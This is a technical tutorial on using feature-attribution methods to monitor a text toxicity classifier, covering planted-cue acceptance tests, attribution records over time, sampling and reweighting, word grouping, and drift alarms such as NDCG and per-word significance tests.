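The best method for one classifier can work poorly for another. The gradient norm found nearly every cue in BERT, but for the LSTM it ranked the single-token cue first in only 37% of comments. The cue was usually still near the top, with a mean rank of 2. On film reviews, the same method reached 95% or more for single-token cues. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged.

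Gradient times input failed on BERT. It ranked the single-token cue first in 41% of comments, but the cue's mean rank was 33, so its average rank in the other 59% must have been about 55, near the bottom of a typical comment. The method apparently detected the cue but often gave it a large negative value.

BERT's design may explain this. Before its first layer, BERT subtracts the mean of each token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the score almost unchanged. If the software takes the gradient before this step, gradient times input should be close to zero for every token, and its sign would mean little. A team that wants to use this method on a Transformer because it takes little compute should check where its software takes the gradient and test the attributions.

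For integrated gradients on BERT, a baseline of zeros gave the same precision as gradient times input. Using the mask token as the baseline instead raised precision on single tokens to 0.70.

LIME found all the single-token cues in BERT but only 59% of the tokens in token-in-context cues. The mean rank for these was 77, so LIME often ranked one of the two tokens far down the list. A monitor based on LIME could report that a club's name had become influential but miss the word that activates it.

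Each figure comes from one trained classifier and one run, so small differences may not hold up.

### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have tested attribution methods on newer models, but the ones below don't repeat the toxicity experiment. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They measured the share of total attribution that fell on the trigger. This is stricter than measuring the trigger's rank, because a word can rank first with a modest share.

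Deletion gave the trigger 100% of the attribution, sampled Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. If the trigger alone decides the response, exact Shapley values should also give it 100%. The sampled values may have fallen short because of sampling error or because the model responds erratically to prompts with many missing words. With a version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method gave the trigger more than 8%, which shows why step 4 is necessary.

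Tests with known answers can also expose software faults. Using a simple artificial classifier, Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a popular attribution library, normalised the wrong output in its version of the DeepLIFT method. Correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to 0.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested attribution methods on Gemma-2b without planting a cue. They masked the tokens that a method ranked highest, starting with 10% of the text, and asked a second language model to fill the gaps so that the classifier changed its answer. If the answer stayed the same, they masked more, up to half the text. A better attribution method should require less masking to change the answer.

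For a Gemma model fine-tuned on film-review sentences, the gradient norm and deletion required about 32 to 37% masking, compared with 44 to 46% for a random order. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did no better than random, though Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points for integrated gradients, far fewer than usual. With a general instruction-following version of Gemma, even the better methods required 40 to 42%. On news topics, the methods differed little for either version.

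Real spurious cues are also weaker than "#1". *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify them. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, each in about 0.3% of the training data. Inserting the name linked to the opposite label into test reviews reduced accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. Even when a name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points.

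Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the attributions of the planted names with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME and a new method both separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did. The new method traces the output of GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and needs only one forward pass.

A monitor also needs the size of an attribution to reflect how strongly the cue influences the classifier, which a ranking test doesn't check. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) provides some evidence that SHAP values do this for BERT. Planted words in restaurant and business reviews had large SHAP values, which shrank as the researchers weakened the link between word and label.

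For a newer classifier, the most useful things to carry over are the procedure and the warning that success on single tokens doesn't guarantee success on combinations. The 2021 scores shouldn't guide the choice of method. The gradient norm has some further support on fine-tuned Transformers, and deletion, which Bastings and colleagues didn't test, did well on both Llama and Gemma. Integrated gradients did poorly in several of these setups, although its settings were often unfavourable.

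### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two common tests need no planted cue and no retraining. Let r be the words that a method ranks highest and m(x) the classifier's probability for its original decision. DeYoung and colleagues define:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's probability when the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. If the top words are important, comprehensiveness should be high because removing them should weaken the decision, and sufficiency should be low because they should nearly support the decision by themselves. For example, if a comment's toxicity probability is 0.95 with the full text, 0.30 without the top words and 0.90 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05.

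DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens so that the scores don't depend on one cut-off. They also score a random ordering of the tokens for comparison. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for the random ordering.

Researchers still use both tests, for example in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). The tests' main weakness is that cut-up texts are unlike real ones, so a drop in the classifier's confidence may come from losing important evidence or from the broken language. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured what share of altered texts were less probable under the model than 99% of the originals. For the instruction-following Gemma, the share was 20 to 81% after deletion and 93 to 99% with a mask token. With fluent replacements, it was mostly below 10%.

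Hardly any altered texts counted as unusual for the fine-tuned Gemma. That is reassuring for ordinary classifiers, but fine-tuning may also have made the model's probabilities less sensitive to unusual language.

Some researchers use a softer version of the tests, described in *Noiser* (2025), that hides only part of each token's vector, so no word disappears completely. The amount hidden depends on the size of the token's attribution, whereas the original tests treat all the top words alike.

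Comprehensiveness also favours methods that resemble it. When the test removes a single word, no method can score higher than deletion, because deletion by definition picks the word whose removal lowers the classifier's score most.

A team also cannot compare these scores between two versions of a classifier. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two classifiers that add up fixed weights for four words. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The attributions are exactly right for both classifiers. Yet if we remove the words in order of importance and average the total drop in output after each removal, comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first classifier and 0.90 for the second, which relies on fewer words.

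Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any word order could achieve for a given classifier and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so they use an approximate search for longer ones.

### An acceptance test for a new monitor

A team can combine these ideas into a test to run before relying on a monitor. The pass marks below are suggestions based on what the better methods achieved.

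1. For each of the three cue types, train a copy of the classifier with its usual tokeniser and training settings. Continue only if the copy labels at least 99% of cue texts correctly, the control scores about 50%, and accuracy on ordinary texts falls by less than one point.
2. Run the attribution method on 500 cue texts for each type, using the same settings as the live monitor. Require a precision at k of at least 0.9 and a mean rank of 3 or less. With 500 texts, the margin of error for a single-token precision of 0.9 is about 0.03.
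3. Plant an ordinary word in 0.3% of training texts and vary how often it matches the label. Its average attribution should rise as the match becomes more reliable.
4. Put two interchangeable cues in the same text. Deletion may give both a value near zero, as it did for the two insults in the earlier toy example.
5. Repeat the test with at least two more random seeds, and again after any change to the classifier's design, the tokeniser or the attribution settings.

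On the Wikipedia data, only the gradient norm would have passed step 2 for BERT. Its values are unsigned and unsuitable for comparing versions, so a team with this result could use it to find influential words, then delete those words to measure their effect.

A team that uses a hosted classifier can't retrain it with planted cues, but it can run the full test on a similar open model to check its software and settings. It can then measure comprehensiveness on the hosted classifier, checking whether removing the words the method ranks highest lowers the probability of the predicted class more than removing random words does. Passing the planted-cue test shows only that the method can find cues like the ones planted.

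## Building a record of attributions over time

A released classifier keeps the same weights until its team replaces it. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) describes the logic of a deployed model as fixed. The same text therefore always gets the same score, and it gets the same attributions if the attribution settings don't change. If the average attribution of "idiot" changes between September and November, the texts must have changed.

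Any randomness in the attribution method weakens this inference. Zafar and colleagues left LIME out of their experiments because they couldn't have distinguished its random variation from drift. Changing the placeholder that replaces hidden words would also mislead a monitor. In SHAP's software tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, hiding "like this" in "I like this movie" lowers the logit for "positive" from 5.16 to 0.60 with mask tokens, but only to 4.22 with an ellipsis.

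### One record for texts and another for versions

A new version of the classifier can change attributions even if the texts stay the same, so a team needs two records. For the live record, the team runs one frozen version of the classifier on incoming posts and tracks the attributions to see changes in the texts. To see changes in the classifier, it also keeps a probe record, which contains the attributions from every version on a fixed set of texts, the probe set.

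At a release, both kinds of change can occur together. Let A(f, T) be a word's average attribution when classifier f scores the texts T. If the team runs the old version for one more week alongside the new one, it can separate the two effects:

A(new, Nov) − A(old, Sep) = [A(old, Nov) − A(old, Sep)] + [A(new, Nov) − A(old, Nov)]

Suppose "idiot" has an average attribution of 1.5 with the old version in September, 1.0 with the old version in November and 1.4 with the new version in November. The change in texts lowered the average by 0.5 and the new version raised it by 0.4, but a dashboard that switched to the new version in November would show only a fall of 0.1.

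Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, used a fixed probe set of 500 texts to compare a classifier after each pass through its training data. The same design works for deployed versions. For each text, Dhayalkar converted the attributions into shares of the total:

shareⱼ = |φⱼ| / Σₖ |φₖ|

The drift between two versions of a classifier is 1 minus the rank correlation of their tokens' shares of attribution, averaged over the probe set. In one experiment, 80% of the training texts contained a planted token that matched the label. The token's share of attribution peaked around the third of five training passes, while accuracy on clean texts stayed high.

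Rank correlation gives unimportant words as much influence as important ones. In a ten-word text, swapping the top two words adds 0.012 to the drift, the same as swapping the bottom two. Shares discard the sign of each attribution, so the probe record should also keep the original attributions.

A useful probe set contains ordinary posts, posts with suspected spurious cues, and pairs of posts that differ in only one cue. The team must keep these texts out of the training data, or a new version of the classifier may have memorised them. Editing the set would make new attributions no longer comparable with earlier ones, so as the language changes, the team can add a second, dated probe set and run the old version on that too.

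A team that uses a hosted service can rescore the probe set every week. If the scores change, the provider has probably changed the model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, applied one fraud detector to card transactions from four successive periods. The share of attribution on the top five features fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17. Because the detector was unchanged, this shift came entirely from the transactions. Ozechi also trained new detectors and found that the old detector's explanations were consistently less faithful to the new detectors than fresh explanations were. Each stored attribution therefore needs a label for the model version that produced it.

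### Choosing which posts to explain

Computing attributions for every post usually requires too much processing, so the team has to take a sample, which it should select as posts arrive. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), which examines sampling for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, notes that samples collected afterwards contain only what is still public. They would miss the posts that moderators had removed.

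A random sample shows how often each word occurs, but it contains few harmful posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky to be harmful. In a sample with only 27 harmful posts, most insults would appear once or not at all.

Flagged posts provide many more examples of harmful content. Among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful or sensitive, Majumdar and colleagues judged 83.7% harmful. But a flagged sample leaves out the harmful posts that the classifier missed. The researchers also examined the 1,000 unlabelled posts closest in meaning to the labelled ones, and judged 34.6% of them harmful. A monitoring team could similarly sample posts that score below its threshold but are close in meaning to flagged ones.

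Sampling only flagged posts can also hide a change in how people use a word. Suppose a slur has an attribution of 1.5 in attacks and 0.1 when members of the group use it among themselves, and the classifier flags only the attacks. If uses within the group rise from 10% to 60% of all uses of the slur, its average attribution in random traffic falls from 1.36 to 0.66, while its average in the flagged sample stays at 1.5.

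Posts near the threshold show which words could reverse a decision. A sample of only these posts leaves out confident mistakes, such as a disguised threat to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.02. It also distorts the record when attributions satisfy completeness. Posts with similar scores then have similar attribution totals, so a higher attribution for one word tends to come with lower attributions for others.

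User reports are another possible source. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures harmful content and warn that people don't report content they were looking for. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured share of views that went to harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

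The team needs to sample small languages and communities separately, as their own strata. A community that writes 1% of posts would supply about 100 posts to a random sample of 10,000, too few to track attributions for most words. A fixed quota of 500 would make that community's attributions easier to track, but pooling the quotas without reweighting them would misrepresent the site as a whole. Stratifying also won't show differences between groups that nobody thought to separate.

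### Combining unequal samples

A team can select risky posts more often and still estimate averages for all traffic. Pinterest selects items each day with a probability that increases with their views and with a risk score from its safety models. A small constant gives low-risk items some chance of selection. Analysts then weight each item by 1/p, where p is its selection probability. The same correction should work for attributions:

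average = Σ (φᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ)

A word's weighted average attribution covers the sampled posts that contain the word, with each post weighted by the number of posts it represents. Suppose a team samples 10% of risky posts and 1% of the rest. A word appears in 50 sampled risky posts with an average attribution of 0.30, and in 10 other sampled posts with an average of 0.05. The 50 risky posts represent 500 posts on the site, and the 10 others represent 1,000. The weighted average is 0.13, while the plain average of the 60 sampled posts is 0.26.

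Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example it is about 21, so the 60 posts provide roughly as much information as 21 equally weighted ones.

If the team stores each post's selection probability, language and community, it can calculate averages for any subgroup later without taking a new sample. Pinterest uses one daily sample in this way for different countries and parts of its site. It also counts views rather than posts, so widely seen items matter more. Counting either is reasonable for attributions, but switching from one to the other would look like drift.

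### Frequency and attribution per occurrence

Suppose a sample contains N posts, and n of them contain a given word. The word's attribution is zero in the other posts, so its average over all posts has two factors:

average per post = (n / N) × (sum of the word's attributions / n)

The first factor is the word's frequency, and the second is its attribution per occurrence. If a post contains the word twice, the team adds the two attributions and counts the post once.

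| Sample of 10,000 posts | Posts with the word | Attribution per occurrence | Average per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference window | 200 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Live window, case A | 600 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Live window, case B | 200 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

The average per post triples in both cases. In case A, three times as many posts contain the word, but its average effect in those posts is the same. In case B, the word is no more common, but it now appears in contexts where the classifier gives it more weight. A rise in the word's frequency can also cancel out a fall in its average effect. If 600 posts contained the word, with an effect of 0.033 in each, the average across all posts would still be 0.002.

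When both factors change, a team can divide the total change between them:

change = (change in frequency × mean attribution per occurrence) + (change in attribution per occurrence × mean frequency)

Each mean is the average of the values from the two windows. If each window has 10,000 posts, and the word goes from appearing in 200 posts with an average attribution of 0.10 to 400 posts with an average of 0.15, its average attribution across all posts rises by 0.004. The change in frequency accounts for 0.0025 of this, and the change in attribution per occurrence accounts for 0.0015.

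*TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) offers the same choice for combining SHAP values over a dataset. It can sum a word's unsigned values, which gives common words more weight, or average them over the word's occurrences.

The method used to combine explanations can matter a great deal. *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) combined LIME explanations of research abstracts in two ways and tested how well each resulting ranking identified influential words. The averaged version scored 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the standard version and 0 for a random order.

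These researchers kept only the 15 most influential words per abstract, which would distort a monitoring log. Suppose a word occurs in 200 posts, with an attribution of 0.40 in 50 of them and zero in the rest. Its average attribution per occurrence is 0.10, but a log that stores only the top words would record 50 posts at 0.40. The word's average attribution across all posts would still be right, but the log would understate how often the word occurs and overstate its attribution per occurrence. The log should therefore include every word, even those with attributions near zero.

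The record also needs a measure of uncertainty for rare words. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) presents a probabilistic model that allows for noise and irrelevant occurrences. A simpler safeguard is to store the number of posts and the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of that number.

### Two repairs from a study of graphs

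Researchers have found similar problems in classifiers that read graphs, which are networks of points joined by connections. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) froze a graph classifier and an attribution method that scores each connection's importance. They then changed the incoming graphs and corrected the usual measure of attribution drift in two ways.

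The first repair divides a connection's average importance by how often the connection is present. Otherwise, importance falls whenever a connection becomes rarer, even if the classifier relies on it just as much when it appears. To test the repair, Szandala and Raczkowski added a decoy pattern that disappeared on the same schedule as a predictive one but carried no information about the label. They then ranked connections by how much importance they lost. The predictive pattern accounted for 62% of the top-ranked connections with the repair and none without it.

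The second repair groups connections by role, which depends on how many links the points at each end have, because the number identifying a point may refer to something else in the next graph. Randomly renumbering the points, without altering the graphs themselves, changed the original measure by 0.69 on artificial graphs and 0.83 on real Bitcoin transaction networks, but did not change the grouped measure.

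The study tested only graphs, so applying these repairs to text is an inference. The first carries over directly, since dividing a word's average attribution per post by its frequency gives its attribution per occurrence. The second suggests grouping words with the same function, such as different spellings of an insult. This parallel is looser because someone has to decide which words belong together, whereas a formula determines a connection's role in a graph.

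The study also compared two denominators for the first repair. Suppose a word falls from 200 posts to 100 and keeps its attribution of 0.10 per occurrence. Dividing its total attribution by its current frequency still gives 0.10, while dividing by its frequency in the reference window gives 0.05, which reflects the drop in frequency. A team that stores frequency and attribution per occurrence separately can calculate both.

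### Grouping new words and spellings

Spelling variants show why groups are useful. Suppose "idiot" appears in 200 posts, with an average attribution of 1.5 per occurrence. Later, 120 posts use the normal spelling, still at 1.5, and 80 use "1d1ot", at 0.25. The row for "idiot" shows only that the word has become rarer. A row for both spellings shows that frequency is unchanged but average attribution has fallen from 1.5 to 1.0, which suggests that some users are evading the filter.

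A lexicon is the simplest way to define groups. Havaldar and colleagues use either LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories, or topics that software finds by looking for words that occur together. The categories are the same for every model and far fewer than the tens of thousands of tokens, so the researchers could use them to compare two language models. New slang won't be in a lexicon, so a team should track the share of unlisted words. A rise may mean the lexicon is out of date.

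The team should calculate a group's attribution per occurrence by adding up the attributions of all its words and dividing by the number of posts that contain any of those words. Averaging each word's average would give a word seen two times the same influence as one seen 2,000 times.

Embeddings can place posts in groups without a word list. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) cluster earlier texts by their embeddings, fix the cluster centres and assign each new text to the nearest centre. In their experiments, using more than about ten clusters made the method only slightly more sensitive.

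The method found a real problem in search queries on a design website. The measure of drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high, mostly because of one cluster, which contained gibberish and queries in languages other than English. A change in how the site processed such queries had caused the rise. Gupta and colleagues also show example texts and distinctive words for each cluster. A moderation team would need the same kind of information to interpret its own clusters. One weakness is that the method assigns even posts on a completely new topic to the nearest existing cluster, so the record should include each post's distance from its cluster's centre.

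A team can also group texts by concept. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on posts from a Reddit forum. This type of network describes each text with a few features from a larger set, in this case four of 128. A language model named the features, and the researchers tracked how often each appeared and grouped those that occurred together or followed similar trends. They didn't calculate attributions, but a moderation team could use such features to separate, say, posts about self-harm from posts about video games before averaging a word's attributions.

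Groups can be too fine or too coarse. When Szandala and Raczkowski used a finer scheme that produced thousands of roles, they detected only 20 to 40% of the changes. In another test, connections moved but kept the same role, so the move did not show in the group total. If one insult replaces another in the same group, the group's row may not change, so the team should also keep the rows for individual words.

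### Splitting a word by context

A word with several senses needs more than one row. *SST-BERT at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) describes a way to find these senses by pooling the vectors that a language model gives the word in different contexts from two periods, then clustering them. A cluster with vectors from only the later period suggests a new sense, and one from only the earlier period suggests a lost sense. In live traffic, a minimum cluster size would prevent one odd sentence from registering as a new sense.

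A team should take these vectors from a separate, frozen language model. If it used the classifier's own vectors, a new sense that the classifier doesn't distinguish could end up in an old cluster.

Suppose "gammon" appears in 300 posts in each window. In the reference window, 270 posts use it for food, with an attribution of 0.05, and 30 use it as a political insult, with an attribution of 0.80. The average attribution per occurrence is 0.125. In the live window, each sense accounts for 150 posts, and the average rises to 0.425. The attribution within each sense hasn't changed, so the entire rise comes from the new mix of senses.

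### A sample record for one week

The invented record below combines these choices for a forum. The first table describes how the team produced the numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Live window | 23–29 November 2026 |
| Reference window | 7 September–4 October 2026 |
| Classifier | Toxicity model, version 7 |
| Attribution settings | Whole-word deletion, mask token, logit |
| Random sample | 10,000 of 840,000 posts, selected on arrival |
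| Extra samples | 1,000 flagged posts; 1,000 near the threshold; 500 from each of six small communities |
| Stored for each post | Text, time, language, community, score, selection probability, distance from cluster centre, all word attributions |
| Grouping | Lexicon version 5; embedding model version 2; ten clusters |
| Unlisted words | 3.1% of words, compared with 2.4% in the reference window |
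| Probe check | 500 texts rescored with version 7; no attribution changed by more than 0.001 |
| New classifier version | None |

The second table contains the word rows, calculated from the random sample. Each cell gives the reference value followed by the live value. A full record would also include the standard errors.

| Word | Context or spelling | Posts per 10,000 | Attribution per occurrence | Average per post |
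|---|---|---|---|---|
| gammon | Food | 270 → 150 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.0014 → 0.0008 |
| gammon | Political insult | 30 → 150 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.0024 → 0.0120 |
| gammon | All | 300 → 300 | 0.125 → 0.425 | 0.0038 → 0.0128 |
| idiot | Normal spelling | 200 → 120 | 1.50 → 1.50 | 0.0300 → 0.0180 |
| idiot | "1d1ot" | 0 → 80 | none → 0.25 | 0 → 0.0020 |
| idiot | All | 200 → 200 | 1.50 → 1.00 | 0.0300 → 0.0200 |

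The total number of posts containing each word is the same in both windows, so a simple count of "gammon", or of "idiot" in all its spellings, would show no change. The team still needs a statistical test to decide whether the changes in attribution exceed ordinary weekly variation.

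## Setting tests and thresholds for an attribution alarm

Every row in a weekly attribution record will differ a little from the reference window because each sample contains different posts. An alarm therefore needs a number that summarises the change and a threshold that this number rarely crosses in a normal week. To get the number, a team can compare the order of the most influential words, test each word separately, or train a second classifier to tell old attributions from new ones.

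### Comparing rankings

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud platform for building and running models, compares rankings with a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Let a(f) be the average attribution of feature f in the reference data. Let fᵢ be the feature ranked i-th in the reference data and f′ᵢ the feature ranked i-th in the live data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives this formula:

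DCG = Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σᵢ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

NDCG takes only the order of the features from the live data, and all the values from the reference data. A score of 1 means the order hasn't changed, and SageMaker raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* that they wanted a drop of several places to matter more for an important feature than for an unimportant one.

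If words A, B and C have reference attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, iDCG is 0.6/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.1/2 = 0.839. If A and B swap places in the live window, DCG is 0.3/1 + 0.6/1.585 + 0.1/2 = 0.729, and NDCG is 0.729/0.839 = 0.87. The table gives NDCG for other live orders, including some with a new word N that had no attribution in the reference window.

| Live order | NDCG | Alert below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
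| A, B, C | 1.00 | No |
| A, C, B | 0.97 | No |
| B, A, C | 0.87 | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.70 | Yes |
| A, B, C, N | 1.00 | No |
| A, N, B, C | 0.94 | No |
| N, A, B, C | 0.68 | Yes |

A new word that enters at the bottom of the ranking leaves the score at exactly 1, and even one that enters in second place doesn't trigger an alert. This is a serious weakness for moderation, where new slang is a main reason for monitoring.

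The live attributions affect NDCG only through their order. If they became 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, or all grew tenfold, NDCG would stay at 1. But if A and B changed order, even narrowly at 0.44 and 0.46, NDCG would fall to 0.87. In the 2025 journal version of *Explanation Shift*, Mougan and colleagues raised both inputs of a model by one unit, which changed the distributions of SHAP values but not their order. In another test, they gradually added people from a group that was missing from the training data, and NDCG levelled off once the group made up roughly 20 to 40% of the new data.

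An NDCG alert also doesn't identify which feature's attribution changed, because the score covers all features together. The sample log entry in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* has a score of 0.764 and no feature name.

### Commercial monitoring tools

AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor, which raises these alerts, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. SageMaker Clarify, which calculates the attributions, closed to new customers on the same date, according to a list by the cloud consultancy Classmethod (2026).

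For new projects, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends a set of open-source programs built on Evidently AI and MLflow. The page lists attribution drift among their functions, but it gives instructions only for monitoring data quality, accuracy and bias. Two of the programs compare each input feature with its reference distribution. By default, one sends an alert when more than 30% of features have drifted, and the other when more than 5% have. If each feature were tested separately at the 5% level, about 5% would appear to have drifted by chance alone, so the second program would send an alert in about half of all normal weeks.

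Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning has a built-in signal for attribution drift in tabular data and lets users set the thresholds. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a similar function for categorical and numerical features. For text, Nigenda and colleagues monitored embeddings by comparing each new text's vector with those of the training texts. This method detects input drift but doesn't show which words influence the classifier, so a moderation team will probably have to build its own attribution alarm.

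An alarm that names a feature has proved useful at Google. As *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes, an engineer received an alert in October 2019 that one feature had become less important to models that recommend content to billions of people.

### Training a second classifier

The explanation shift detector of Mougan and colleagues looks at whole explanations rather than average ranks. It has four steps:

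1. Calculate attributions for reference examples that the original model didn't see in training.
2. Calculate attributions for the live examples with the same model and method.
3. Label the reference explanations 0 and the live ones 1, and train a second classifier on half of them to predict the label.
4. Measure the second classifier's AUC on the other half.

AUC is the probability that the second classifier gives a randomly chosen live explanation a higher score than a randomly chosen reference one. A value near 0.5 means it can't distinguish them, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. If the second classifier is linear, its weights show which features changed. For example, Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on Californian census data from 2014 and applied it to data from 2018. Explanations changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth.

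If the attributions satisfy completeness, a shift in the classifier's scores always comes with a shift in the explanations. Completeness means that each score equals the baseline score plus the sum of its attributions, so two windows with the same distribution of explanations must also have the same distribution of scores.

This argument assumes a constant baseline score. A baseline made of mask tokens may score differently at different lengths, so the team should log its score as well. The argument also fails for deletion, which doesn't satisfy completeness. For example, the earlier toy classifier gives a score of 2 to any text with "idiot", "moron" or both. If posts containing both insults replaced harmless posts, the scores would rise from 0 to 2, but every deletion attribution would stay at 0.

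Attributions can change without changing the distribution of scores, because the changes can cancel out. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the reference data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The scores still have the same distribution, between 1 and 3, but the attributions of both features have changed. The same thing would happen on a forum if users replaced one insult with another that the classifier weighted equally.

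### An experiment with correlated inputs

Mougan and colleagues also tested a change in the correlation between two inputs that left each input's own distribution the same. They drew 50,000 pairs of numbers from two independent normal distributions, and another 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2. The model, a set of decision trees, had learned to predict the product of the two numbers.

They compared the sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

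| Quantity compared | p-value, first feature | p-value, second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| SHAP values | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The attributions changed because the model responds to the combination of the two numbers. If the model had learned their product exactly, each number's Shapley value, measured against the original data, would be half the product. The product is positive in 50% of independent pairs and 56% of correlated ones. Similarly, "you" and "idiot" could each stay as common on a forum as before but appear together more often.

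The p-values are tiny in large part because of the sample size. The gap between the cumulative distributions is only about 0.08, and with 500 pairs in each set it would give a p-value of about 0.03.

Attributions can also prevent false alarms. When the researchers shifted a third input that was unrelated to the target, the input test detected the change, but the attributions and predictions stayed the same. A text monitor should similarly not raise an alarm over new words that the classifier ignores.

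The effect of a new correlation between two inputs depends on the model. If a linear model adds the inputs and the Shapley calculation uses a fixed background, each attribution depends only on its own input, so the correlation doesn't change the distribution of either attribution. Mougan and colleagues derive a change for this case only because their formula accounts for correlations in the new data.

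The choice of Shapley variant therefore matters too. In their 2023 preprint, Mougan and colleagues used variants that account for dependence between features. In the journal version, they compared one such variant with one that breaks the dependence, using linear models on four census tasks, and the AUCs were almost identical (for example, 0.736438 and 0.736439). But the test compared California with Puerto Rico, where individual features also differ, so it can't show how the variants perform when only a correlation changes.

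The AUC also varies with the choice of models. Mougan and colleagues tested the same data change on 42 pairings of an original model and a second classifier. The AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625, and a limit of 0.6 would have raised an alarm for 12 of the pairings. A team therefore can't reuse a limit from another system.

Simpler methods did about as well as the researchers' detector in some of the tests. In one, the researchers increased the correlation between inputs and measured how closely each method's signal rose in a straight line with it, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their detector scored 0.99, a distance between the two sets of predictions scored 0.97, and NDCG scored 0.52. When they instead added a new group of people, the detector scored 0.98 and a KS test on the inputs scored 0.99. These scores don't measure how often each method would raise a false alarm.

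All of this evidence comes from tables with a fixed set of columns, and Mougan and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method is useful for language. To apply it to posts, a team could make one column per word and enter zero when the word is absent. The AUC would then also rise when a word became more common, so to detect a change in attribution per occurrence, the team has to compare only posts that contain the word.

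### Testing each word

For a common word, a team can divide the change in attribution per occurrence by its standard error:

t = (live mean − reference mean) / √( s²_live/n_live + s²_ref/n_ref )

Here s is the standard deviation of the word's attributions and n is the number of posts that contain it. In the earlier forum record, the mean for "gammon" rose from 0.125 to 0.425, with 300 posts in each window. Because the posts mix food and political insults, the standard deviations are 0.225 and 0.375. The standard error is 0.025, so t is about 12, far larger than chance would produce. The team needs a separate test for changes in the word's frequency.

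This formula is unreliable for rare words. The team can instead pool the posts from both windows, shuffle them, split them at random and record the difference between the two halves. After many repeats, the p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, set thresholds this way for each feature's effect on a model's errors. Their method requires labels, but the team can shuffle stored attributions without them.

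### Correcting for thousands of tests

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A team that tests 5,000 words each week should therefore expect 5,000 × 0.05 = 250 false alarms a week. A single test repeated weekly has a 93% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 5,000 words, the limit on each p-value becomes 0.05/5,000 = 0.00001. The chance of any false alarm in a week is then at most 5%, but the correction will miss many moderate changes because it raises the size of change required from about 2 standard errors to 4.4.

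The Bonferroni limit also excludes the rarest words. There are only 252 ways to split ten posts into two groups of five, so a word with five posts in each window can't get a two-sided p-value below about 0.008. To pass the limit with a shuffling test, a word needs at least 11 posts per window and the team needs to run about 100,000 shuffles. It makes sense to track words with fewer posts in groups instead of testing them individually, which reduces the number of tests.

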